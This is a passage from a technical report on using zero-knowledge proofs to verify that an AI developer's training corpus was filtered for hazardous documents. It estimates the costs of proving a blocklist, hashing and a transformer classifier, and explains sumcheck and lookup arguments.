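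RISC Zero proofs also have a market price. In March 2026, Boundless, a network where independent operators sell proofs, reported a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles and a capacity of 400 trillion cycles a day. Succinct runs a similar market for SP1, but it charges by a unit that reflects the resources each proof uses, so the price per cycle varies.

| zkVM and setting | Cycles proved per second | Cost per billion cycles |
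|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero, one H100, 2025, without recursion | 1.1 million | $0.51 at $2 per GPU-hour |
| RISC Zero, Boundless network, 2026 | 4.6 billion | $0.04 |
| SP1, one H100, 2025, without recursion | 3.45 million | $0.16 at $2 per GPU-hour |
| SP1, four RTX 4090s | 1.1 to 16 million | $0.03 to $0.41, if a card rents for $0.40 an hour |
| Jolt, MacBook processor, 2026 | over 2 million | no rental price |
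| Jolt, MacBook GPU, 2026 | over 10 million | no rental price |

The Boundless price is a thirteenth of what RISC Zero would have cost on the rented H100. Newer software and cheaper cards explain some of the gap. Ethproofs, which tracks the proving of Ethereum blocks, now bases its cost estimates on the consumer RTX 5090 because most provers use it. But the price may also be too low to last, because Boundless pays its operators in its own tokens, according to crypto.news. SP1's results on the RTX 4090s suggest that $0.04 is plausible for simple instructions but optimistic for instructions that take more work to prove.

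A developer with a secret corpus could not buy proofs on such a market, because whoever makes the proof has to see the documents. It would have to run the prover on its own machines, so $0.04 only indicates what that might cost.

### Lessons from proving blockchain blocks

Ethereum's developers want one party to prove each block so that others can check the proof instead of repeating the computation. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time to prove a block has fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost has fallen by a factor of 45.

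This industry can handle a job the size of the blocklist. a16z crypto puts an Ethereum block at hundreds of millions of cycles. At 300 million cycles per block, the blocklist would take as many cycles as 2 million to 20 million blocks, which Ethereum produces in nine months to eight years at one block every 12 seconds. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* estimated in 2025 that keeping up with Ethereum would take a cluster of about 160 RTX 4090s, costing $300,000 to $400,000. The developer has no 12-second deadline, so it can prove the batches over several weeks on whatever hardware is cheapest.

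The 45-fold drop in proving cost may not apply to text processing. Hashing and signature checks make up much of the work in a block, and precompiles handle both. Checking text against a blocklist mostly involves loading bytes, following a table and branching, so it benefits from faster general proving but not from a faster signature circuit. Hagopian also warns against using a program's normal running time to estimate the work of proving it. Fast text search on ordinary processors depends on caches and on vector instructions that handle many bytes at once, and a zkVM's simulated processor usually has neither.

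Some of the speed also came from weaker security. According to Kadianakis, many zkVMs relied on unproven mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers have since disproved, so a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. An attack on an 80-bit system takes about 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, steps, while the training run in the worked example takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An attack step takes much more work than a training operation, but 80 bits is still a thin margin against a prover that owns a frontier training cluster. The Ethereum Foundation has asked zkVM teams for 128 bits of proven security by the end of 2026.

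Programming errors are a more immediate danger. In 2026, the audit firm zkSecurity described a testing tool that had found seven bugs across SP1 and two other zkVMs. The tool had also reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero. Most of the seven would make a zkVM reject a correct run or execute a program wrongly. A soundness bug is worse for a verifier, because it can let a developer falsely prove that a hazardous document passed the filter.

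### The cost of the blocklist and the hashing

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has about 6,000 terms, and a document with two or more of them goes on to the classifier. A well-written program can search for all the terms in one pass. It loads each byte, looks up the next state in a table, checks for a match and moves on, which takes around 10 cycles per byte. Converting capitals, normalising Unicode and tracking which terms have already appeared could raise this to 100. The normalisation has to be part of the proved program, because otherwise an invisible character inside a term could hide it from the search.

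Applying the blocklist to 60 terabytes therefore takes between 6 × 10¹⁴ and 6 × 10¹⁵ cycles, which costs $24,000 to $240,000 at $0.04 per billion cycles. The work would occupy the whole Boundless network for 1.5 to 15 days, or a single MacBook running Jolt on its GPU for 2 to 19 years.

Checking the documents against the commitment is a separate cost. SHA-256 processes input in 64-byte blocks, and the corpus has about 9.4 × 10¹¹ of them. If a hand-made circuit needs 7,500 constraints per block, hashing the corpus takes 7 × 10¹⁵ constraints. To compare constraints with cycles, we can use a16z crypto's estimate that the Jolt prover performs fewer than 800 multiplications per cycle, while Plonk, an older and widely used proof system, performs at least 800 per constraint. If a constraint costs as much as a cycle, hashing the corpus costs $280,000.

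Running SHA-256 as a compiled program might be cheaper. Georghiades wrote in *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown* that Jolt could prove the hashing of "dozens of KB" in under 2 gigabytes of memory, using 700 megabytes per million cycles. At that rate, 2 gigabytes is enough for about 2.9 million cycles. If Jolt can hash 50 kilobytes in that many cycles, each byte takes 57 cycles, and hashing the corpus would take 3.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles and cost about $140,000.

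Proof-friendly hash functions such as Poseidon reduce this cost by working with field elements rather than bits. Hashing the corpus with Poseidon, at about 300 constraints per 64 bytes, would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ constraints and cost $11,000.

| Work on 60 TB | Size | Cost at $0.04 per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, 10 cycles per byte | 6 × 10¹⁴ cycles | $24,000 |
| Blocklist, 100 cycles per byte | 6 × 10¹⁵ cycles | $240,000 |
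| SHA-256 as a compiled program | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles | $140,000 |
| SHA-256 as a hand-made circuit in an older proof system | 7 × 10¹⁵ constraints | $280,000 |
| Poseidon | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ constraints | $11,000 |

With SHA-256 and an efficient blocklist, the hashing costs 6 to 12 times as much as the filtering, while with Poseidon the blocklist costs more than the hashing. But Poseidon is much newer than SHA-256 and has had less scrutiny. a16z crypto has no confidence in hash functions of this kind and notes that the Ethereum Foundation is moving away from them. If someone found a way to produce two documents with the same Poseidon hash, a developer could commit to one and train on the other. A good SHA-256 precompile would be a safer way to save money. If it cost a tenth as much as the compiled program, the hashing would cost $14,000, only slightly more than with Poseidon.

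The blocklist and the hashing together cost between $35,000 and $520,000, or at most about 0.5% of the cost of the $100 million training run. At the price of the rented H100, they would cost $440,000 to $6.6 million. Even $6.6 million might be acceptable to a developer with a strong reason to prove its filtering.

### Proving the search directly

A custom proof of the text search could avoid most of the zkVM's work on the blocklist. Reef, a research system that Angel and colleagues presented in 2024, proves that a committed document matches, or does not match, a regular expression (a formula for a text pattern). Like the fast search program, Reef uses an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads.

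For the single term "ricin", the state is the number of letters matched so far. After "ric" the machine is in state 3. An "i" moves it to state 4, and an "n" moves it to state 5, which counts as a hit. Each move is a row in a fixed table, such as (3, i, 4). To prove the search, the prover uses a lookup argument to show that every move is in the table, and also shows that each move starts in the state where the previous one ended.

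A list of 6,000 terms with 12 letters each needs at most about 72,000 states, and a table with a row for each combination of state and possible byte has about 18 million rows. Searching the corpus takes one lookup per byte, or 6 × 10¹³ lookups. Even if each lookup cost as much as a whole zkVM cycle, the search would cost about $2,400, a tenth of the lowest figure for the zkVM. Counting the distinct terms and normalising the text would add to this cost. Reef's ability to skip parts of a document that do not affect the result would not help here, because a listed term could appear anywhere.

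Engineers could build the automaton into a zkVM as a precompile and leave the normalisation and counting to ordinary code. The saving would matter only once hashing was cheaper, because SHA-256 would still cost $140,000 or more, nearly the whole bill.

The proof can also omit the searches of documents that go to the classifier and cover only the 90 per cent that skip it. If the developer sends a document to the classifier without proving that it contains two listed terms, the only effect on safety is that the document gets a stricter check.

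### Deduplication, parsers and neural networks

Deduplication is harder to divide into batches, because the program has to compare each document with all the others. The prover can still rule out exact copies by hashing the text of each document, sorting the 15 billion hashes and showing that each is greater than the one before it. It also shows that the sorted list has the same entries as the original, as in the memory check. At 100 cycles per hash, the comparisons take 1.5 × 10¹² cycles and cost about $60. These hashes must leave out the random numbers used in the commitment, which would give identical texts different hashes. To avoid hashing the corpus twice, the developer can hash each text first and then hash the result together with its random number.

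Near-duplicates, such as two copies of a news story with different headlines, take much more work to find. A common method applies many hash functions to every short run of words and compares the smallest results. Running 100 hash functions at each of 15 trillion tokens, at 5 cycles per hash, takes 7.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles and costs $300,000, more than even a slow blocklist.

The developer can avoid this overhead by removing duplicates before it commits to the raw corpus. Deleting documents cannot add hazardous text, so a verifier who cares only about the filter loses no assurance.

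The developer can also extract text from HTML before committing. The filter would still cover all the text used in training, but the verifier could no longer tell whether that text came from a public crawl or had been rewritten by the developer to pass the filter. To keep the link to the crawl, the developer would have to prove that the parser ran correctly. If the HTML were ten times as long as the text and the parser took 100 cycles per byte, this proof would cover 6 × 10¹⁶ cycles and cost $2.4 million, not counting hashing.

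The parser's code is another obstacle, because many pipelines use Python libraries with long chains of dependencies, which developers would have to compile for the zkVM or rewrite. Hagopian estimates that an Ethereum client shares about 90 per cent of its code with the version that runs inside a zkVM. That code was already in languages that compile to machine instructions, so a Python pipeline would probably need more rewriting.

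Tokenisers also have large dependencies, but the prover does not have to run one inside the proof. It can supply the tokens as part of the witness, and a short program can decode them and compare the result with the document. This proves that the tokens spell out exactly the filtered text, which is enough to keep hazardous documents from entering at this step, though it does not prove that the tokeniser split each word in the usual way.

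No comparable shortcut makes a zkVM practical for the neural classifier. The classifier's 1.2 × 10²¹ operations consist of 6 × 10²⁰ pairs, each a multiplication followed by an addition. If a zkVM took 1,000 cycles to emulate each pair in software, the proof would cost $24 trillion. Even with simple integer arithmetic at 10 cycles a pair, it would cost $240 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose floating-point precompiles for checking parts of a training run, but the classifier has to run in full on 1.5 billion documents. Proving that requires a circuit designed for large matrix multiplications.

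## Turning a transformer classifier into a provable circuit

The classifier in the worked example is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Suppose it has 24 layers and represents each token with 1,024 numbers. The layers then contain 302 million weights, and a table with one row for each of 100,000 possible tokens contains another 102 million, for a total of about 400 million.

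The classifier looks up each token's row in the table, which turns a document of 1,000 tokens into a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,024 columns. Every layer then changes this matrix in two stages. In attention, 16 "heads" compare each token with the others and mix their numbers according to how well they match. In the feed-forward stage, the classifier multiplies the matrix by a 1,024 × 4,096 weight matrix, applies a curved function (an activation) to each result, and multiplies by another weight matrix to get back to 1,024 columns. A normalisation step before each stage keeps the numbers in a steady range. After the last layer, the classifier computes a single score and compares it with the threshold.

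### Quantisation and rescaling

Proof systems calculate with elements of a finite field, so a neural network's fractions must first be converted to integers. Quantisation does this by multiplying each number by a fixed scale and rounding the result. With a scale of 10, 0.6 becomes 6 and −0.7 becomes −7, which is 90 in the field of integers modulo 97.

Adding two such numbers leaves the scale at 10, but multiplying them raises it to 100. The product of 6 and −7 is −42, which stands for −0.42. Without rescaling, the numbers would grow tenfold with each multiplication until they wrapped around the clock, so the classifier divides −42 by 10 and rounds to −4. Field division can't do this, because on the clock −42 divided by 10 is 54 (10 × 54 is 540, which is the same hour as −42).

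The prover instead supplies the rounded result, −4, and a remainder, −2. It then proves that −42 = 10 · (−4) + (−2) and that the remainder lies between −5 and 4. Without the limit on the remainder, the prover could claim a result of 3 with a remainder of −72. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), an early proof system for large language models, handles rescaling this way.

Real systems use finer scales and much larger fields. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) represent each value with 16 bits in a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements. The sum of 1,024 products of 16-bit numbers takes at most 42 bits, so it doesn't wrap around. When they tested this representation on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on one dataset and by 0.3 and 0.4 on two others.

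A proof of this kind covers only the integer version of the classifier, so the developer has to filter with that version. Small changes in perplexity are also weak evidence that the integer version filters like the original, which depends on how many documents near the threshold are classified differently.

### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying the document's 1,000 × 1,024 matrix by the 1,024 × 4,096 feed-forward weights takes 4.2 billion multiplications. Writing a constraint for each would make the proof hopelessly large. But checking a matrix product is much easier than computing one, as a test named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows. Suppose the prover claims that A times B is C:

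```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier picks a random vector r, say (2, 3), and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. Multiplying B by r gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by that gives (104, 236). Multiplying C by r also gives (104, 236), so C passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in C, Cr would have been (104, 239) and the check would have failed.

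The prover must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r was (2, 3), it could replace the bottom row of C with (46, 48), which also gives 236. When r comes after the commitment, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1 divided by the field size, which is negligible for a field of 2²⁵⁴ elements.

The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times and never multiplies two matrices. For the feed-forward product, this takes about 9 million multiplications instead of 4.2 billion.

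### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, and a verifier of the hazard filter may not see the document. The sumcheck protocol reduces the claim further, to one about a single value of A and a single value of B.

It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial. Let x be the row and y the column, each 0 or 1. Then A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the four entries of A, B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y gives those of B, and C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy gives those of C. Cryptographers call these multilinear extensions. They also have values at points that are not entries of the matrix, such as row 2 and column 3, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds there:

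C(2, 3) = A(2, 0) · B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) · B(1, 3)

The left side is 100, and the right side is 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 = 100. If any entry of C were wrong, C's polynomial would differ from the true one, and the two would agree at very few points. The verifier can therefore choose the row and column at random and check the whole product at that one point.

To prove the sum on the right, the prover replaces the index that takes the values 0 and 1 with a variable X and sends the polynomial

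g(X) = A(2, X) · B(X, 3) = 40 + 18X + 2X².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random value for X, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144. Finally, it checks that A(2, 4) is 9 and B(4, 3) is 16, whose product is 144. A prover who lied about the sum would have to send a different quadratic, which could agree with the true one at at most two points.

For the classifier's matrices, the sum has 1,024 terms instead of two. Each term's position takes ten bits to write, and the protocol handles one bit per round, halving the number of terms each time. After ten short rounds, the verifier again has one claim about A and one about B.

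Before the rounds begin, the prover uses the verifier's random point to combine the rows of A into a single row and the columns of B into a single column. This takes one pass over each matrix. For the feed-forward product, that means reading about 5.2 million entries, roughly 800 times fewer than the number of multiplications in the product. In general, multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix takes abn multiplications, while the prover's work for the proof is proportional to an + nb. If every dimension doubles, the multiplication takes eight times as much work and the proof takes four times as much.

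*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) gets the same growth rate with a related test that uses powers of a single random number. The method splits large matrices into pieces, proves each piece and merges the proofs recursively. Wang has applied it to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

Qu and colleagues sped up the prover's pass over the matrices. Every entry is a 16-bit integer, so the prover can compute the possible multiples of a random number once, by repeated addition, and look them up instead of multiplying. It also skips the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two. For one feed-forward product in GPT-2, this reduced the proving time on a single processor thread from 0.25 to 0.037 seconds.

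Even so, proving the product takes about 80,000 times as long as computing it would on a GPU. The product consists of 75 million multiply-adds, which would take about 0.4 microseconds at the speed of Meta's H100s. This comparison favors the GPU, because the proof was timed on a single thread.

### Linking the operations

At the end of a sumcheck, the verifier is left with two claims, such as A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. If B is a weight matrix, the prover proves the claim about B with a polynomial commitment, which allows a committed polynomial's value to be proved at a single point. A is the output of the previous operation, so the prover next has to justify the claim about A for that operation. The proof therefore runs backwards, from the score to the document.

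*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving how a committed language model performs on an auditor's test data, describes the check that links the layer proofs in this chain. Each proof must start from exactly the point and value that the previous proof produced. Otherwise the developer could give 24 valid proofs about 24 unrelated layers.

Some operations need almost no proof. For example, each stage of a transformer adds its output to its input, and the value of that sum at a random point is the sum of the two values there.

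### Functions that resist equations

The rest of the classifier is harder, because a constraint can only add and multiply field elements, and four common transformer functions need exponentials, division or square roots. Two of them use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Function | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the row | Turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1 |
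| GELU | roughly z · sigmoid(1.702z) | Activation in the feed-forward stage |
| SwiGLU | z · sigmoid(βz) · z′ | Activation in many newer models, with two inputs |
| Layer normalisation | (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) | Keeps each token's numbers in a steady range |

For division and square roots, Qu and colleagues avoid computing the function inside the circuit. The prover works out the answer in the ordinary way and supplies it, and the circuit only checks it. An integer z is x/y rounded to the nearest integer exactly when

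y(2z − 1) ≤ 2x ≤ y(2z + 1) − 1.

For 50/7, the answer 7 passes because 91 ≤ 100 ≤ 104, while 8 fails because it would require 105 ≤ 100. The rounded square root y of x must satisfy (2y − 1)² ≤ 4x ≤ (2y + 1)² − 1. For x = 50, the answer 7 passes again because 169 ≤ 200 ≤ 224. Each of these operations takes a single check that a number lies in a given range, whereas earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of relations to prove one.

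The exponential has no inverse that a few multiplications could check, so current systems use lookup arguments for it, as they do for range checks.

### Lookup arguments

The table in a lookup argument is public. Here is one for GELU with only five rows, in which inputs count halves and outputs count tenths:

| Input | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | GELU(−1.0) ≈ −0.2 |
| −1 | −2 | GELU(−0.5) ≈ −0.2 |
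| 0 | 0 | GELU(0) = 0 |
| 1 | 3 | GELU(0.5) ≈ 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | GELU(1.0) ≈ 0.8 |

Suppose the classifier applies GELU three times, with secret inputs 1, 0 and 1 and outputs 3, 0 and 3. After the prover has committed to these values, the verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both sides turn each pair into one number by adding the input to 10 times the output. The secret pairs become 31, 0 and 31. The prover also commits to how often it used each row, which is once for (0, 0) and twice for (1, 3).

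If every secret value is in the table, the two sides of this equation are equal for any β:

1/(β + 31) + 1/(β + 0) + 1/(β + 31) = 1/(β + 0) + 2/(β + 31)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup and the right side has one for each row in use. A prover who claimed that GELU(0.5) was 0.4 would have the pair (1, 4), which becomes 41. No row gives 41, so no fraction on the right could cancel 1/(β + 41), and the equation would fail for almost every β. The verifier therefore tests it at one random β. The prover supplies the fractions as extra values and uses sumcheck to prove the sums and that each fraction times its denominator is 1.

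Sun and colleagues call their version of this method tlookup. Many older lookup arguments had to process the values in sequence, which is inefficient on GPUs. In tlookup, the prover can compute all the fractions in parallel, and its work grows only linearly with the number of lookups and table rows.

The verifier has to know the table or rebuild it because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a prover who could choose the table could choose the activation function.

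### Splitting large numbers into digits

A real table has many more than five rows, but the 65,536 needed for a function of a 16-bit input are manageable. *NanoZK* (2026) uses tables of this size for softmax, normalisation and the activations, and reports that perplexity changed by less than 0.0001. It measured its proofs only on very small transformers, with complete blocks 128 numbers wide, and its GPU figures for a model the size of GPT-2 are projections.

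Matrix products are larger, because rescaling comes after the multiplication. A table covering every 32-bit input would have 4.3 billion rows. Sun and colleagues avoid this by splitting each number into the rescaled result and the remainder, each with its own table of 65,536 rows. The table for the rescaled result also applies the activation if it is a simple one such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

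The same idea works for range checks. To prove that 50,000 fits into 16 bits, the prover writes it as 195 × 256 + 80 and looks up 195 and 80 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255. Peng and colleagues describe a system that splits inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. Splitting an input into more pieces makes the tables smaller but requires more lookups.

Qu and colleagues use a lookup argument called Lasso. For m lookups in a table of n rows, split into c pieces, the prover's main work is committing to about 3cm + c · n^(1/c) numbers. Using more pieces adds work for each lookup but makes each piece smaller. With 2³² rows and four pieces, the prover commits to about 12 numbers for each lookup and 1,024 for all the pieces together.

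Splitting works for range checks because the prover can test each digit separately. Most functions can't be split this way. For example, GELU(a + b) is not a simple combination of GELU(a) and GELU(b). The exponential can be split, because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), and Sun and colleagues built their proof of attention on this property.

### Attention in zkLLM

Each attention head computes three matrices from the document, called the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives one score for each pair of tokens. The head divides these scores by a constant, and softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies the weights by V, so each weight determines how much of a token's values goes into the result. Sumcheck can prove the two matrix products, but the softmax between them still has to be proved.

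A single lookup table for softmax is infeasible because every output depends on the entire row of scores. Qu and colleagues count 2⁵¹² possible inputs for a row of only 32 scores of 16 bits each.

Sun and colleagues' solution in *zkLLM*, called zkAttn, starts from the fact that subtracting the same number from every score in a row does not change the softmax. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, whose natural logarithm is 2.408. Subtracting 2.408 from each score gives −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, whose exponentials are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These add up to 1, so they are the softmax outputs and no division is needed.

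The prover supplies the shift of 2.408 without proving how it found the value. The circuit only checks that the outputs in each row add up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding. This is enough because every output shrinks as the shift grows, so only one shift gives the right sum.

The remaining exponentials all have negative inputs, which the prover splits into digits. For the last score, 2.408 is 2 + 0.4 + 0.008, so

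exp(−2.408) = exp(−2) · exp(−0.4) · exp(−0.008) = 0.135 · 0.670 · 0.992 = 0.090.

Four tables of ten rows, one for each decimal place, replace a table of 10,000 rows. If a high digit is large enough to make the result practically zero, its table only has to distinguish zero from non-zero digits. The lowest digits multiply the result by something very close to 1, so the prover ignores their effect and only shows that they are valid digits.

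Sun and colleagues reuse this method for the activations. The sigmoid of z equals the first output of a softmax over the two scores z and 0, so a proof of softmax also covers GELU and SwiGLU. For normalisation, one lookup scales the variance down to a manageable range and another gives the inverse of its square root.

In 2024, "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reported a proof of inference for a model with 13 billion parameters, generated in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took 1 to 3 seconds to check. Earlier work had mostly dealt with small image networks.

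### What zkGPT and OpenLLM changed

The main advance in zkGPT is that it rounds less often. Each rounding needs a range check, and Qu and colleagues found that range checks took more of the prover's time than any arithmetic. Their technique, constraint fusion, merges neighbouring steps and rounds only once at the end. For example, to normalise a row, earlier systems rounded the mean, the variance and the standard deviation separately. zkGPT substitutes the formulas into each other and rounds only the standard deviation. The result is at least as accurate, because a single rounding always gives the integer closest to the exact value.

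Fusion cannot remove every rounding. The exponential table accepts only integers, so the scores must be rounded before the lookup. zkGPT subtracts the largest score in each row, looks up the exponentials in one table, and combines the softmax division with the multiplication by V so that both share one rounding.

The other change, circuit squeeze, makes better use of a processor's cores. Proof systems that apply sumcheck to one layer at a time leave many cores idle because each layer is small. In zkGPT, the prover has already committed to every rounded intermediate result, so it can place all the checks side by side and prove them together instead of finishing one layer's proof before starting another.

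With these changes, zkGPT proved GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. It took 33.2 seconds without fusion and 36.5 seconds without squeezing. ZKML, an earlier system based on Plonk, took 4,026 seconds to prove the same model. zkLLM took 15.8 seconds, but on an A100 GPU that Qu and colleagues estimate has 30 times the computing power of their processor. The elliptic curve zkGPT uses offers about 100 bits of security, below the 128 bits that the Ethereum Foundation has asked of zkVMs.

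How much zkGPT and zkLLM prove is disputed. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial proof of concept for a single token, and zkLLM as a proof of particular components such as softmax. Sun and colleagues claim that zkLLM, their system, proves the entire inference process. Gailly and colleagues, most of whom work at Lagrange Labs, have a rival system to promote, but a developer planning a hazard filter should still treat the zkGPT and zkLLM timings as estimates for the main operations rather than for a finished product.

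*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) breaks a language model into reusable basic operators, each with its own proof protocol, and combines these into proofs for different architectures. A developer could in principle assemble an encoder classifier from such operators without designing a new system. The paper reports smaller proofs, faster verification and better numerical accuracy than earlier work.

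OpenLLM's proofs are also non-interactive, so the public could check them too, and OpenLLM claims speeds competitive with the best interactive protocols. Interactive protocols can require sending a lot of data. Qu and colleagues measured 2.24 gigabytes for one interactive proof of GPT-2, compared with 101 kilobytes for zkGPT.

### Which operations take the most time

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation when a transformer runs normally, but nonlinear functions and rounding take up most of it in a proof. Of zkGPT's 21.8 seconds, lookups took 12.1 seconds, or 56 per cent. The layer-by-layer sumchecks took 5.7 seconds, combining the resulting claims took 3.2, and committing to the intermediate values took 0.8.

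Liang and colleagues give a finer breakdown for larger models and longer inputs. They timed each type of operation on an A100 for four language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each reading 512 tokens:

| Part of the proof | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 56–64% of the total |
| Matrix products inside attention | 4.6–10.3 seconds |
| All other matrix products | 4.1–6.0 seconds |
| Normalisation | 2.6–3.1 seconds |
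| Activations | 3.0–5.0 seconds |
| Total | 41–59 seconds |
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 138–206 seconds |

These totals are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers rather than timings of a complete proof, and linking the operations could add to them. The proportions are more informative, because they show that softmax takes longer than all the other operations combined, although it accounts for a tiny part of the arithmetic in an ordinary run.

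Softmax takes so much time because the number of scores grows with the square of the document's length, and each score needs several lookups. The size of the matrices in zkGPT's test suggests an input of only 32 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about attention in a 1,000-token document.

Committing to the weights takes longer than the proof, but the developer does it only once and reuses the commitment for every document. Liang and colleagues measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would take less than a minute, which is negligible when filtering 1.5 billion documents. The prover still has to commit to each document's intermediate values separately.

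### Adapting the proof to a hazard classifier

All these systems target models that generate text. The classifier in the worked example is an encoder, which reads a whole document and produces one score. The operations are largely the same, but the resources needed to prove them differ.

To generate text, a model must run again for every new token, and each run depends on the tokens before it. Gailly and colleagues note that proving this process directly would need either a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally intensive simulation of memory. DeepProve avoids both by proving that the finished text is correct, and it handles about 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2. An encoder doesn't have this problem because it reaches its decision in one pass through the layers.

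An encoder also doesn't need the output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next word. With 100,000 tokens, that layer would have 102 million weights, whereas a single score needs only 1,024. Omitting the layer reduces proving time only slightly, because sumcheck handles large matrices efficiently. In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, the output layer took between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent of the proving time.

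Attention in both directions can be a bigger change. In a text generator, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so a document of s tokens has s(s + 1)/2 scores in each head. In an encoder, each token attends to the whole document, which gives s² scores. For a 1,000-token document and the example's dimensions, Qu and colleagues' formula gives about 9 million roundings for attention in one layer of a generator and 17 million for an encoder. The difference would be small for a prover that already works on all s² scores, as Liang and colleagues' does.

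Softmax takes 32 million checks per layer of the example classifier, counting one rounding and one exponential for each score. Everything else in the layer takes about 16 million with zkGPT's merged roundings. The document therefore needs more than a billion checks over 24 layers, about two-thirds of them for softmax. A classifier that read documents in shorter pieces would need far fewer, because halving the length of a piece halves the number of scores per token.

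The hazard filter also has to keep the documents' tokens secret. In zkGPT, the weights are secret but the input is public, because the user who sends a question already knows it. For the filter, the prover must tie the secret tokens to the committed document and show that it took the right row of the embedding table for each one. It can express this lookup as a matrix product, multiplying the table by a matrix whose rows each have a single 1 to mark the token and zeros elsewhere. The circuit has to check that every row has this form, because otherwise the prover could feed the classifier a harmless blend of several tokens.

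The last operation is the comparison with the threshold. Many classifiers apply a sigmoid to turn the final score into a probability, but the prover can skip this by converting the threshold instead. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.197, since that is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1. With a scale of 1,000, the classifier removes every document whose score s is at least 2,197. If keep is 1 for a document that stays and 0 for one that goes, the prover must show that keep is 0 or 1 and that

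keep · (2,196 − s) + (1 − keep) · (s − 2,197)

lies between 0 and 65,535. For a score of 2,500, a keep of 0 gives 303, which is in the range. A keep of 1 gives −304, which in a field of 2²⁵⁴ elements is an enormous positive number and appears in no table. The comparison needs only one range check, but without it the developer could compute every score correctly and still keep the documents that the classifier had rejected.

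## Proving the classifier ran on every document

The classifier in the worked example reads 1.5 billion documents, the tenth of the raw corpus that the blocklist sends on. If the developer made a separate proof for each document, and each proof were 101 kilobytes, the size of a zkGPT proof, the proofs would fill about 150 terabytes. The corpus itself takes up only 60 terabytes. Checking the proofs at 0.4 seconds each, as with Liang and colleagues' system, would take 19 years. The developer therefore has to cover many documents with each proof and then compress the proofs.

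### What the documents can share

The developer commits to the classifier's weights only once, but each proof must open this commitment, which means proving one value of the weight polynomial. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found that this step took almost as long for 64 tokens as for 2,048 in proofs of fine-tuning. A longer input therefore reduces the step's time per token, and so does stacking many documents in one proof.

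Stacking also reduces the prover's work on the matrix products. For one document, the prover reads about 5.2 million entries in the feed-forward product. If it stacks 1,000 documents into a matrix with a million rows, it reads 1,028 million entries, of which only 4 million are weights. It therefore reads about 1.03 million entries per document, a fifth as many as before. The sumcheck still takes ten rounds, because the matrices share a dimension of 1,024. Wang's method for matrix products has a similar advantage, since the prover can reuse a proof about a weight matrix in later multiplications.

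The documents can also share lookup tables. In the equation that checks lookups, the table's side has one fraction for each row, however many lookups the prover makes. But a small field limits how many lookups can go into one equation. On the 97-hour clock, a prover could falsely claim 97 times that GELU(0.5) is 0.4. This would add 97/(β + 41) to the left side, which equals zero because 97 is zero on this clock, so the check would miss the false claims.

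A field of 2²⁵⁴ elements is too large for this attack. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a field of about 2.1 billion elements because arithmetic is fast when each number fits in a single machine word. One document in the worked example needs about 1.15 billion checks, so two documents would need more checks than the field has elements. Sable's prover therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and counts separately how often each group uses each row of the table. It then proves the table's side for all groups together.

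Some proof systems also need a setup phase, which depends on the circuit's shape rather than on the document. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes running DeepProve's setup once for inputs of up to 64 tokens and reusing it for many proofs. In *NanoZK*, proving the feed-forward stage takes 43 seconds with the setup and 6.3 seconds without it. A developer that pads its documents to a few standard lengths needs only a few setups.

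In Solberg's timings, proving one 4,096-token text with Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, took 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving four such texts together took 253 seconds, about a third less than proving them one by one. Sharing would probably save less time for the classifier, because its weights account for less of the work.

### What each document needs of its own
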